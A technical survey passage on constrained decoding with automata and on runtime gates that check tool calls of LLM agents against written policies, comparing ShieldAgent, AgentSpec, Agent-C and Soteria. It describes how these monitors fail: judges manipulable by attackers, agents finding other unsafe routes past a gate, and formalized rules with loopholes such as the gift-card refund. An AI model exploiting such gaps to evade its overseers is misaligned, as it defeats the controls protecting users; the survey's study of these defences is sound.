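Dang and colleagues prove that combining an HMM with an NFA always weights each text by its number of accepting paths. Their database-query tests used an NFA, so this distortion may partly explain why the HMM did worst there with a single particle.

### How large the DFA becomes

An NFA with k + 1 states can enforce the constraint that the k-th token from the end of a text must be a keyword. It can stay in its start state on every token, but on a keyword it may also enter a chain of states that accepts after exactly k − 1 more tokens.

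To check whether the k-th token from the end is a keyword, a DFA has to record which of the last k tokens were keywords, since any of them could end up in that position. Each of the 2^k possible patterns needs its own state. If two patterns differ at some position, appending the same tokens to both until that position is k-th from the end makes one text valid and the other invalid. For k = 20, the NFA has 21 states and the DFA has more than a million.

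Sun and Meel list ten families of rules with gaps like this. The table shows four, with sizes given up to a constant factor.

| Rule | NFA states | DFA states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The k-th token from the end is a keyword | k | 2^k | k = 20: 20 against 1 million |
| Some keyword out of k occurs exactly once | k | 3^k | k = 20: 20 against 3.5 billion |
| Some keyword out of k occurs on both sides of a separator word | k | 2^k | k = 20: 20 against 1 million |
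| Some keyword out of k repeats r tokens apart | rk | k^r | k = 5, r = 10: 50 against 9.8 million |

For the "exactly once" rule, a DFA must track whether each of the k keywords has occurred zero times, once, or more than once, which gives 3^k combinations. Each path of the NFA tracks only one keyword.

The gap can be much smaller in practice. For the SQL grammar in Dang and colleagues' database-query tests, the character-level NFA had 7,999 states and the DFA had 57,263, about seven times as many. The token-level NFA had 31,858 states, and the program ran out of memory while building the DFA.

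Tool calls can also cause exponential growth. Dang and colleagues give the example of a function with optional whole-number arguments x₁, ..., xₙ and y₁, ..., yₙ, where a valid call must include both members of at least one pair (xᵢ, yᵢ). The NFA grows linearly with n, but the smallest DFA grows exponentially. If all the x arguments come first, a DFA has to record which of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of them the call included.

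An engineer who controls the schema could avoid this by requiring the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, and so on. A DFA would then need to record only whether a complete pair has appeared and whether the current pair's x is present. Choosing a good variable order for an OBDD has the same effect.

Some rules have no small NFA either. For example, if the second half of a 2n-bit text must repeat the first, an NFA needs a different state for each of the 2ⁿ possible first halves. *A Formal Language Perspective on Factorized Representations* (Kimelfeld, Martens and Niewerth, 2023) shows that even a context-free grammar for this rule has exponential size, although a representation that can pair matching positions in any order needs only linear size.

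### Automata with one path per text

Exact counting only requires the automaton to be unambiguous, meaning that each accepted text has exactly one accepting path, so a DFA isn't strictly necessary. *Efficient Logspace Classes for Enumeration, Counting, and Uniform Generation* (Arenas, Croquevielle et al., 2019) shows that exact counting and uniform sampling take polynomial time for a broad class of problems with this property.

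The NFA for "the k-th token from the end is a keyword" is unambiguous, because only one position in the text has exactly k − 1 tokens after it. Ctrl-G's recurrence would therefore give exact results on the NFA's k + 1 states if the program summed F over all the states the text could have reached. Testing whether an NFA is unambiguous takes polynomial time, so it is worth doing before building a DFA.

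The separator rule has no small unambiguous automaton. The proof uses a table with a row for each set of keywords before the separator and a column for each set after it, where an entry is 1 if the two sets overlap. This is the same matrix as the one for the hazard in which at least one valve and its heater are both on. Each state that an unambiguous automaton can be in at the separator contributes one of the disjoint rectangles that cover the 1s, so by the same rank bound the automaton needs at least 2^k − 1 states.

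Göös, Kiefer and Yuan (2021) showed in *Lower Bounds for Unambiguous Automata via Communication Complexity* that even when a rule and its negation both have NFAs with n states, the number of states in the smallest unambiguous automaton for the rule can be n raised to a power that grows with log n.

Negation matters because safety rules often forbid a pattern, whereas each of Sun and Meel's families requires a keyword to meet some condition. A prohibition can be much harder to represent than the corresponding requirement. The rule "no keyword occurs on both sides of the separator" needs 2^k states even in an NFA, by the same argument as "no valve and its heater are both on". A mask for this rule is still simple, because after the separator a program only has to block the keywords that came before it.

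### Approximate counting

Counting the texts of length n that an NFA accepts is #P-complete in general. Its hardness can be shown using a formula in disjunctive normal form, whose satisfying assignments are #P-hard to count. An NFA can have one path for each term of the formula and read one variable per token, so that it accepts exactly the satisfying assignments. Arenas and colleagues note that a polynomial-time algorithm for exact counting would imply P = NP.

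They also found the first fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) for this problem. An FPRAS returns an estimate within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in the input size, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Their algorithm was far too slow to use because it took on the order of n¹⁷m¹⁷/ε¹⁴ steps for strings of length n and an NFA with m states. For 64 tokens, 50 states and a tolerance of 10%, that is about 4 × 10⁷³ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

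A later algorithm reduced this to about 3 × 10²⁵ steps. *Towards practical FPRAS for #NFA* (Meel and de Colnet, 2025) reduced it further to about 5 × 10¹⁰, with a running time of order n²m³/ε². All three algorithms process the unrolled automaton one layer at a time and keep a random sample of texts for each state. The earlier two build every sample from scratch to keep the samples independent. Meel and de Colnet instead extend the samples from the previous layer by one symbol. Samples that share part of their path are then correlated, but Meel and de Colnet prove the correlation is small enough for the estimates to remain accurate.

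### How NFA-LM works

Sun and Meel's method, NFA-LM, adapts this algorithm to estimate the chance that an HMM will complete a text in a way that an NFA accepts. Before generation, it processes the unrolled NFA from the last layer to the first and stores a random sample of valid endings for each pair of NFA and HMM states.

1. The program takes the endings stored one layer later and puts each permitted token in front of them.
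2. It discards some of the results at random, so that each ending's chance of remaining is proportional to its probability under the HMM.
3. If the same ending could arrive through several NFA states, the program keeps only the copy from the first of these states in a fixed order. Each ending therefore counts once, along what Sun and Meel call its canonical run.
4. The number of endings left, divided by the sampling rate, estimates the total probability of a valid ending. The program repeats this with many sample sets, averages the results in groups and takes the median of the averages.
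5. It thins out the samples again so that their number doesn't grow from layer to layer.

In the backup example, suppose two steps remain, the NFA is in "waiting", and "waiting" comes before "found" in the fixed order. After a first backup, both states accept a second backup, so the program keeps only the copy from "waiting". If an edit follows the first backup instead, only "found" accepts it, so the program keeps that copy. The program counts three valid endings instead of four accepting paths.

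During generation, the text so far may lead to several NFA states. The program merges the samples stored for these states, again counting each ending once, and averages the estimates over the HMM's hidden states. It then multiplies the language model's probability for each candidate token by the resulting estimate, as Ctrl-G does with an exact value.

The program checks the last token exactly, so every text that NFA-LM returns satisfies the rule, however inaccurate the estimates are. Unlucky sampling could give every possible next token an estimate of zero, and the program would then need a fallback.

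### The error bound

For any given text, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates along it are within a factor of 1 ± ε of the HMM's exact values. Sun and Meel also show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, NFA-LM's distribution over whole texts is within a total variation distance of nε from the one that exact HMM values would give. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of texts.

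The experiments used ε = 0.1 and texts of up to 64 tokens, for which nε is 6.4. Since the distance cannot exceed 1, the second bound guarantees nothing at these settings. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.0016. The running time grows as 1/ε², so this would take about 4,000 times as long.

The measured errors were much smaller than the tolerance. An exact calculation finished within the time limit for 232 of the 500 test cases, and the largest relative error among them was 0.00315. If every estimate were that accurate, the distance would be at most 0.2.

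### Results on 500 rules

In each test case, a model had to write natural text that contained given concepts and followed a rule from one of the ten families. Each rule had an NFA with at most 50 states, and each method had 256 seconds per case. The table gives the results for Gemma-4-E2B, a small open-weight model. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded the quality of the valid texts from 1 to 4.

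| Method | Valid texts | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only described in the prompt | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Token mask (XGrammar) | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G didn't break any rules, but it ran out of time or memory in the remaining cases, mostly those with larger rules. Sun and Meel attribute its higher quality score to its exact probabilities, but errors of 0.3% or less seem too small to explain the difference. More likely, the score is higher because Ctrl-G's average covers only the easier cases.

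The comparison between NFA-LM and the mask is fairer because both completed every case. In one case, some keyword had to appear on both sides of "and". The mask let the model finish its sentence without meeting the rule, and the model then repeated "end" dozens of times before adding "and uses" near the length limit. NFA-LM produced a natural sentence with "uses" on both sides.

A mask is still more than ten times as fast. The larger GPT-5.6 Luna, guided only by the prompt, followed the rule in 61.2% of cases.

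### Larger HMMs and grammars

The error bound does not include the difference between the HMM and the language model. That difference may be large here because the HMM had only 128 hidden states, while GeLaTo's had 4,096. The bound on NFA-LM's running time grows with the square of the number of hidden states, so moving to 4,096 states would multiply that bound by 1,024.

Approximate counting also works in principle for context-free grammars, which can describe nested formats. *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (Meel and de Colnet, 2024) gives the first FPRAS for counting the texts of length n that a grammar generates. The algorithm also estimates the number of satisfying assignments of a DNNF. Computing that number exactly is #P-complete if the DNNF need not be deterministic. *From Alternation to FPRAS* (2025) extends the grammar result to texts of up to n symbols by adding the estimates for each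 length.

Neither result is practical yet. Sun and Meel give the best known running time for grammars, which is on the order of g¹⁴n⁵⁷/ε⁴, where g is the grammar's size. Even for a text of ten tokens, n⁵⁷ is 10⁵⁷. PASTA-G avoids this running time by requiring a deterministic pushdown automaton, which has a single run on each text, but some context-free grammars have no equivalent deterministic automaton.

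## Written policies and tool-using agents

A tool-using agent acts by calling functions such as `send_email` or `transfer`, and its language model writes each call as text. A token mask can guarantee that a call has valid syntax, but whether the call is allowed often depends on a policy written in ordinary prose and on facts outside the call's text, such as how much the agent has already paid the same person.

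Engineers therefore place a shield for tool calls, called a gate, between the agent and its tools. The gate has to check each call before the call takes effect, because emails and many payments cannot be undone once sent.

### Turning rules into an automaton

Ray uses the example of an assistant that handles a user's email and payments under three rules:

- Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
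- Never transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user revokes the assistant's access.

The revocation rule needs only two states, "active" and "revoked". When the user revokes access, the automaton moves to "revoked" and stays there, and the gate then blocks everything the assistant tries to send.

The daily cap is harder because a recipient can be anyone and an amount can be any number, while an ordinary finite automaton reads a fixed set of symbols. Ray therefore adds registers, which store a value for later comparison, and counters, which store whole numbers. For the cap, the automaton keeps one counter for each pair of recipient and day. When the assistant proposes a transfer, the automaton adds the amount to the counter and compares the sum with the cap. With a cap of $500, a short history could look like this:

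| Event | Check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: transfer $300 to Ana | 0 + 300 ≤ 500 | allow |
| Monday: transfer $250 to Ana | 300 + 250 > 500 | block |
| Monday: transfer $250 to Ben | 0 + 250 ≤ 500 | allow |
| Tuesday: transfer $250 to Ana | 0 + 250 ≤ 500 | allow |
| Tuesday: the user revokes access | move to "revoked" | – |
| Tuesday: email Ana | state is "revoked" | block |

The automaton uses new counters each day, so it never needs to reset one. It needs a trustworthy clock, because a wrong date would give the assistant a fresh allowance. For rules such as "only the customer who logged in may see the order", the automaton uses registers. It stores the customer's identity at login and compares it with the identity in each later request.

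The automaton takes one step per call. The time to find a counter grows with the logarithm of the number stored, so finding one among a million takes about 20 comparisons.

Looking up a recipient on the approved list is easy, but the personal-data rule is harder to check because it depends on what an email means. For example, "The tenant in flat 4 has lost her job" identifies someone without a name or number. The automaton has to rely on a classifier or language model to answer a yes-or-no question, called a predicate, and the answer is sometimes wrong.

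### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray's main theorem concerns which rules a gate can enforce if every predicate gets a correct answer. The gate must be sound, meaning that it never lets a violation through, whatever the sequence of proposed calls. It must also be transparent, meaning that it never blocks or changes a call in a sequence that obeys the rule throughout.

A history is acceptable if the agent can still continue it without breaking the rule. A deterministic gate can meet both requirements if and only if two conditions hold. The rule must be a safety rule, meaning that every violation shows up after finitely many calls, and an automaton of the kind the gate runs must recognize the acceptable histories. The proof that these conditions are sufficient is simple, since the gate can run the automaton and block any call that would make the history unacceptable.

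The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" illustrates the other half. Like "the valve must eventually open", it is not a safety rule, and no gate can enforce it. Suppose the agent proposes a payment. If the gate blocks it, the gate is not transparent, because the agent might have confirmed the payment next. If the gate allows it, the agent might never confirm it, and the gate cannot reverse the payment.

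The same argument applies to any rule that is not a safety rule. Such a rule forbids some infinite sequence of calls even though the agent could still comply after any finite beginning of it. A transparent gate therefore has to allow each call in turn, and so it allows the whole forbidden sequence, even if it is able to substitute different calls.

An older kind of monitor, the edit automaton, can enforce the confirmation rule by holding each payment until the agent confirms it. If payments cannot be delayed, the engineer can change the rule to a safety rule that requires confirmation before payment.

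The theorem assumes that blocking a call is harmless. This is reasonable for an assistant whose worst mistakes are actions, but some systems can cause harm by doing nothing. The water tank in the section on shields could overflow while its controller waited, and an assistant can cause serious harm by failing to renew a user's insurance.

### Analysing a policy before deployment

An engineer may want to check that a rule can ever block anything, because a typing error could produce a rule that never applies and gives false confidence.

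Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every policy if the rules can use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so an engineer could write a policy whose forbidden state is reachable exactly when a given program halts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Enforcing that policy would still be easy, because the gate simulates only one step of the program per call.

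The question becomes decidable if counters only go up, each recipient's counters are separate, and each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a constant. Ray shows that the question is then in PSPACE, so a program can answer it using memory polynomial in the length of the rules, though it may take exponential time.

Two simplifications make this possible. With a cap of $500, all totals above $500 have the same effect, so the analysis needs only the values from 0 to 501. Recipients also do not affect one another, so if any history can break the cap, a history with a single recipient can.

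Daily caps, rate limits, revocation and "log in before access" all fit these restrictions. A cap that subtracts refunds does not, because its counter can go down. Neither does "never pay Ana more than Ben", which compares two counters. Such comparisons are a problem even when both counters only go up, because the difference between them can still fall.

### Rules that depend on a learned judge

For predicates such as "contains personal data", the gate usually gets a risk score from a model and blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals.

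The judges' AUC ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. AUC is the chance that a judge gives a random violation a higher score than a random permitted request, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The judges saw only the instructions, not the tool calls or the conversation, so a deployed judge with more context could do better or worse.

To guarantee a target miss rate δ, Ray set the threshold from the scores of n known violations. The threshold is the k-th lowest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)δ rounded down. If k is 0, the gate has to block everything. At a target of 5%, this happened with all 23 judges because each calibration set held only about half of the 35 violations, and the method needs at least 19.

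With a looser target of 10%, the gate based on Gemma-2-9B, one of the judges, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests, which showed a weakness in the judges themselves.

Long tasks need far more calibration data. Keeping the chance of a miss below 5% over 20 calls requires a target of 0.25% per call, which takes at least 399 known violations, unless the engineer calibrates on whole tasks. The guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble the known ones. Calibration on ordinary examples does not protect against people who can manipulate a judge's scores by influencing what it reads.

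Ray then put gates in front of a working agent and ran it 949 times under attack.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | – | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks, but this may be largely because it blocked so many calls. Blocking 78% of calls at random would cut single-call attacks to about 1%. The improvement with the larger judge was not statistically significant.

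A gate can also make some attacks succeed. In 389 paired runs, the stricter gate stopped 34 attacks that had worked without it, but five others worked only with it. The more lenient gate stopped 29, but 22 others worked only with it. Blocking a call changes what the agent tries next, so a judge's scores on a fixed set of examples cannot predict how well the gate will work.

### Weighted rule circuits

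*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a circuit to combine such judgements. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and writes them in temporal logic. The system groups the rules by the actions they govern and builds a circuit for each group, with a learned weight for every rule. When an agent proposes an action, models and other tools determine which facts hold, and the circuit computes a probability for taking the action and one for refraining. Each probability is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules that option satisfies.

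Suppose an action breaks one rule of weight 0.4, and all the other rules hold whether or not the agent acts. Taking the action then has probability 1/(1 + e^0.4) = 0.40, and refraining has probability 0.60. ShieldAgent subtracts the second probability from the first and allows the action if the difference, here −0.20, is no lower than a threshold. With a threshold of −0.25, it would allow the action even though the action breaks the rule. If the rule had weight 2, the difference would be −0.76 and ShieldAgent would block the action.

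Chen and colleagues chose soft weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing them all strictly would block too many safe actions. With soft weights, the rules are no longer hard constraints, even if every fact is correct.

On its own benchmark of attacked web agents, ShieldAgent classified about 91% of cases correctly, wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe ones and identified 90.1% of the broken rules. For each case, it made about ten queries to GPT-4o and took 31 to 34 seconds. The queries probably took up almost all of that time, since a circuit for a few rules takes microseconds to evaluate. Prompting GPT-4o about each rule in turn took 75 to 80 seconds and was less accurate.

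When used to enforce the policy at runtime, ShieldAgent raised the share of completed tasks that followed it from 22.8% to 50.7% on the software platform GitLab, and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a map site.

### Rule engines and checks in code

*AgentSpec* (2025) uses non-probabilistic rules, each with a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. For example, the trigger could be a financial transaction, the condition that the amount exceeds a limit, and the response a request for the user's confirmation. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, with little computation.

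Many rules do not need an engine. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records agent, and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them (74%). Of these, 88 needed only simple checks. For instance, the tool can confirm that a ticket belongs to the user before cancelling it. The other five needed temporal logic or tracking of where information flows.

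A language model wrote the medical requirements, and fewer of those were enforceable (34 of 57). The rest concerned things like tone, invented information and common sense. The requirement "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it" depends on what counts as asking. An engineer could instead enforce a slightly different rule that blocks the compensation tool until the user types the exact word "compensation".

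### Solving at run time

Some policies relate several tool calls and their data. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the example of a shop assistant that may open an order only after looking up the customer, and only if that customer owns the order. The paper's system, Agent-C, translates such rules into first-order logic, which can express conditions on all calls or on at least one call.

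When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and passes the history and the rules to an SMT solver, a program that searches for a solution to logical formulas involving data such as numbers and text. If the solver finds the history consistent with the rules, Agent-C allows the call. Otherwise, it discards the call and has the model write another. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C gives the model an error message.

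A solver lets engineers write rules in an expressive language without working out an automaton for each, but, like other general-purpose solvers, it doesn't guarantee a bound on how long a check takes. First-order logic is undecidable in general, so the solver may stop without an answer. Agent-C executes a call only after a positive answer, so it doesn't execute the call in that case. This protects against violations, but the agent may be unable to act.

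Agent-C also accepts rules such as "after opening a file, close it", but it cannot guarantee that the agent will follow them, as expected from Ray's theorem. If the agent stops before closing the file, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but the file stays open.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver for planning instead of for checking calls. Before acting, the language model writes a plan with branches, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it". The program verifier Dafny tests whether every path through the plan obeys the policy, including rules about required later steps. If a test fails, the model repairs the plan, up to eight times.

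A separate monitor checks each call during execution, since the agent may depart from the plan. The calls and their data are already known, so the monitor can test a formula by going through the history, without a solver. For a rule that relates three calls, a history of 100 calls gives at most a million combinations, which take about 10 milliseconds to check at 100 million operations per second. An automaton would avoid rereading the history by storing what the rule needs, such as the bookings already checked.

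| Design | Prepared in advance | Done for each call | Limit on checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | weighted rule circuits | models judge facts, a circuit combines them | depends on the models |
| AgentSpec | triggers, conditions and responses | test the rules that apply | short if the conditions are simple |
| Symbolic guardrails | checks in the tools' code | run the checks | short for simple checks |
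| Agent-C | logical formulas | run an SMT solver | none in general |
| Soteria | logical formulas and partial plans | test formulas on the history | grows with the history |

In Soteria, planning takes longer than monitoring. Depending on the model, the median planning time was 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per conversation turn, and the slowest 1% of turns took at least 4.7 to 8 seconds. The monitor itself took negligible time, and the median step was faster with it (about 1 second, against 2.5 without it) because the agent spent less time recovering from mistakes.

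### Effects on task success

Task success rose in most of these tests, even though a gate might be expected to make an agent less useful. The table compares agents with and without each system. The range reflects the 10% of unguarded airline runs that Hong and colleagues could not classify.

| System | Model and task | Runs that followed the rules | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail and airline | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
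| Agent-C | GPT-5, retail and airline | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |
| Symbolic guardrails | GPT-5, airline | 70–80% → 100% | 68% → 70% |
| Symbolic guardrails | GPT-5, in-car assistant | 79% → 100% | 59% → 72% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 82.0% → 100% | 52.0% → 88.0% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 87.7% → 100% | 46.5% → 90.4% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, office and file tasks | 55.8% → 100% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

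The 100% figures were guaranteed, because each team measured compliance with the same rules its gate enforced. The gains in task success are more informative. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message explaining why a call failed helps the agent find a permitted alternative. Their improvement on the airline tasks was too small to be statistically significant.

A task counted as successful only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. By this measure, Soteria's success rate averaged 46.9% over four models and three benchmarks, compared with 27.5% for the best competing method in each case. None of Soteria's runs violated the policy. If violations are disregarded, the unguarded Opus agent completed 30.2% of the office and file tasks, more than Soteria's 18.6%.

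The advantage also depends on how many attempts the planner gets. With three repairs instead of eight, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50.8% on the airline tasks over five runs, compared to 48.0% with AgentSpec. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80. He and colleagues did not compare Soteria with Agent-C.

The monitor prevents violations that verified plans alone do not. With verified plans but no monitor, agents broke rules 12 times with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 times with Gemini 3 Flash in 50 airline tasks. Adding the monitor eliminated these violations and raised the success rate from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash.

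In both comparisons, each run by a team promoting a rival system, AgentSpec reduced violations but did not eliminate them. For open-weight models, Kamath and colleagues measured average compliance of 82.3% with AgentSpec and 37.8% without a gate. They note that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to data stored behind the tools, such as who owns an order, which may explain the remaining violations.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a test with a much worse outcome. A gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. The gates in the table blocked every violation of their formal rules, whereas a gate that misses 6% of unsafe actions gives a persistent agent many chances to get through. The survey warns that the test's result needs replication.

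### From prose to formal rules

Every gate of this kind enforces formulas, but companies write policies in prose. Language models can draft the translation, but their drafts often look right and have the wrong meaning. On one benchmark in the survey, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the correct meaning.

Published rules can omit part of a written policy even after experts have checked them. Kamath and colleagues give a policy under which a refund must go to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". Their formula accepts the original method or any other whose name contains "gift_card". It does not check whether the card already exists, so the gate would allow a refund to a new card unless another rule or the tool itself prevented it.

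Soteria's airline rules have a similar gap. An example plan in the paper lets insured passengers cancel only for health or weather reasons, but the formula the monitor enforces accepts any insured booking. An agent that departed from the plan could therefore cancel an insured booking for any reason, and the run would still count as fully compliant.

He and colleagues had a language model draft their rules, then went through each policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. They still found wrong and missing rules when they later audited the results. ShieldAgent has GPT-4o repeatedly refine its own rules and makes human review optional, but a model that misread a clause once may well misread it again.

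Some requirements no longer serve their purpose once an engineer makes them precise. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) discusses drug manufacturers, which must classify each production fault as minor, major or critical and notify regulators of critical ones. A gate can verify that the agent chose one of the three labels and that a fault labeled "critical" led to a notification, but not that a fault labeled "minor" really was minor. Rombach et al. and Bensalem et al. both regard reliably translating policies into enforceable rules as an open problem.

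Certified compilation cannot catch translation mistakes. Ray's analysis can find a rule that never blocks anything, but not one that blocks the wrong things. When rules are too strict, the agent fails at permitted tasks and users tend to complain. Rules that are too loose produce no error message, so reviewers have to search for histories that the formula allows but the written policy forbids.
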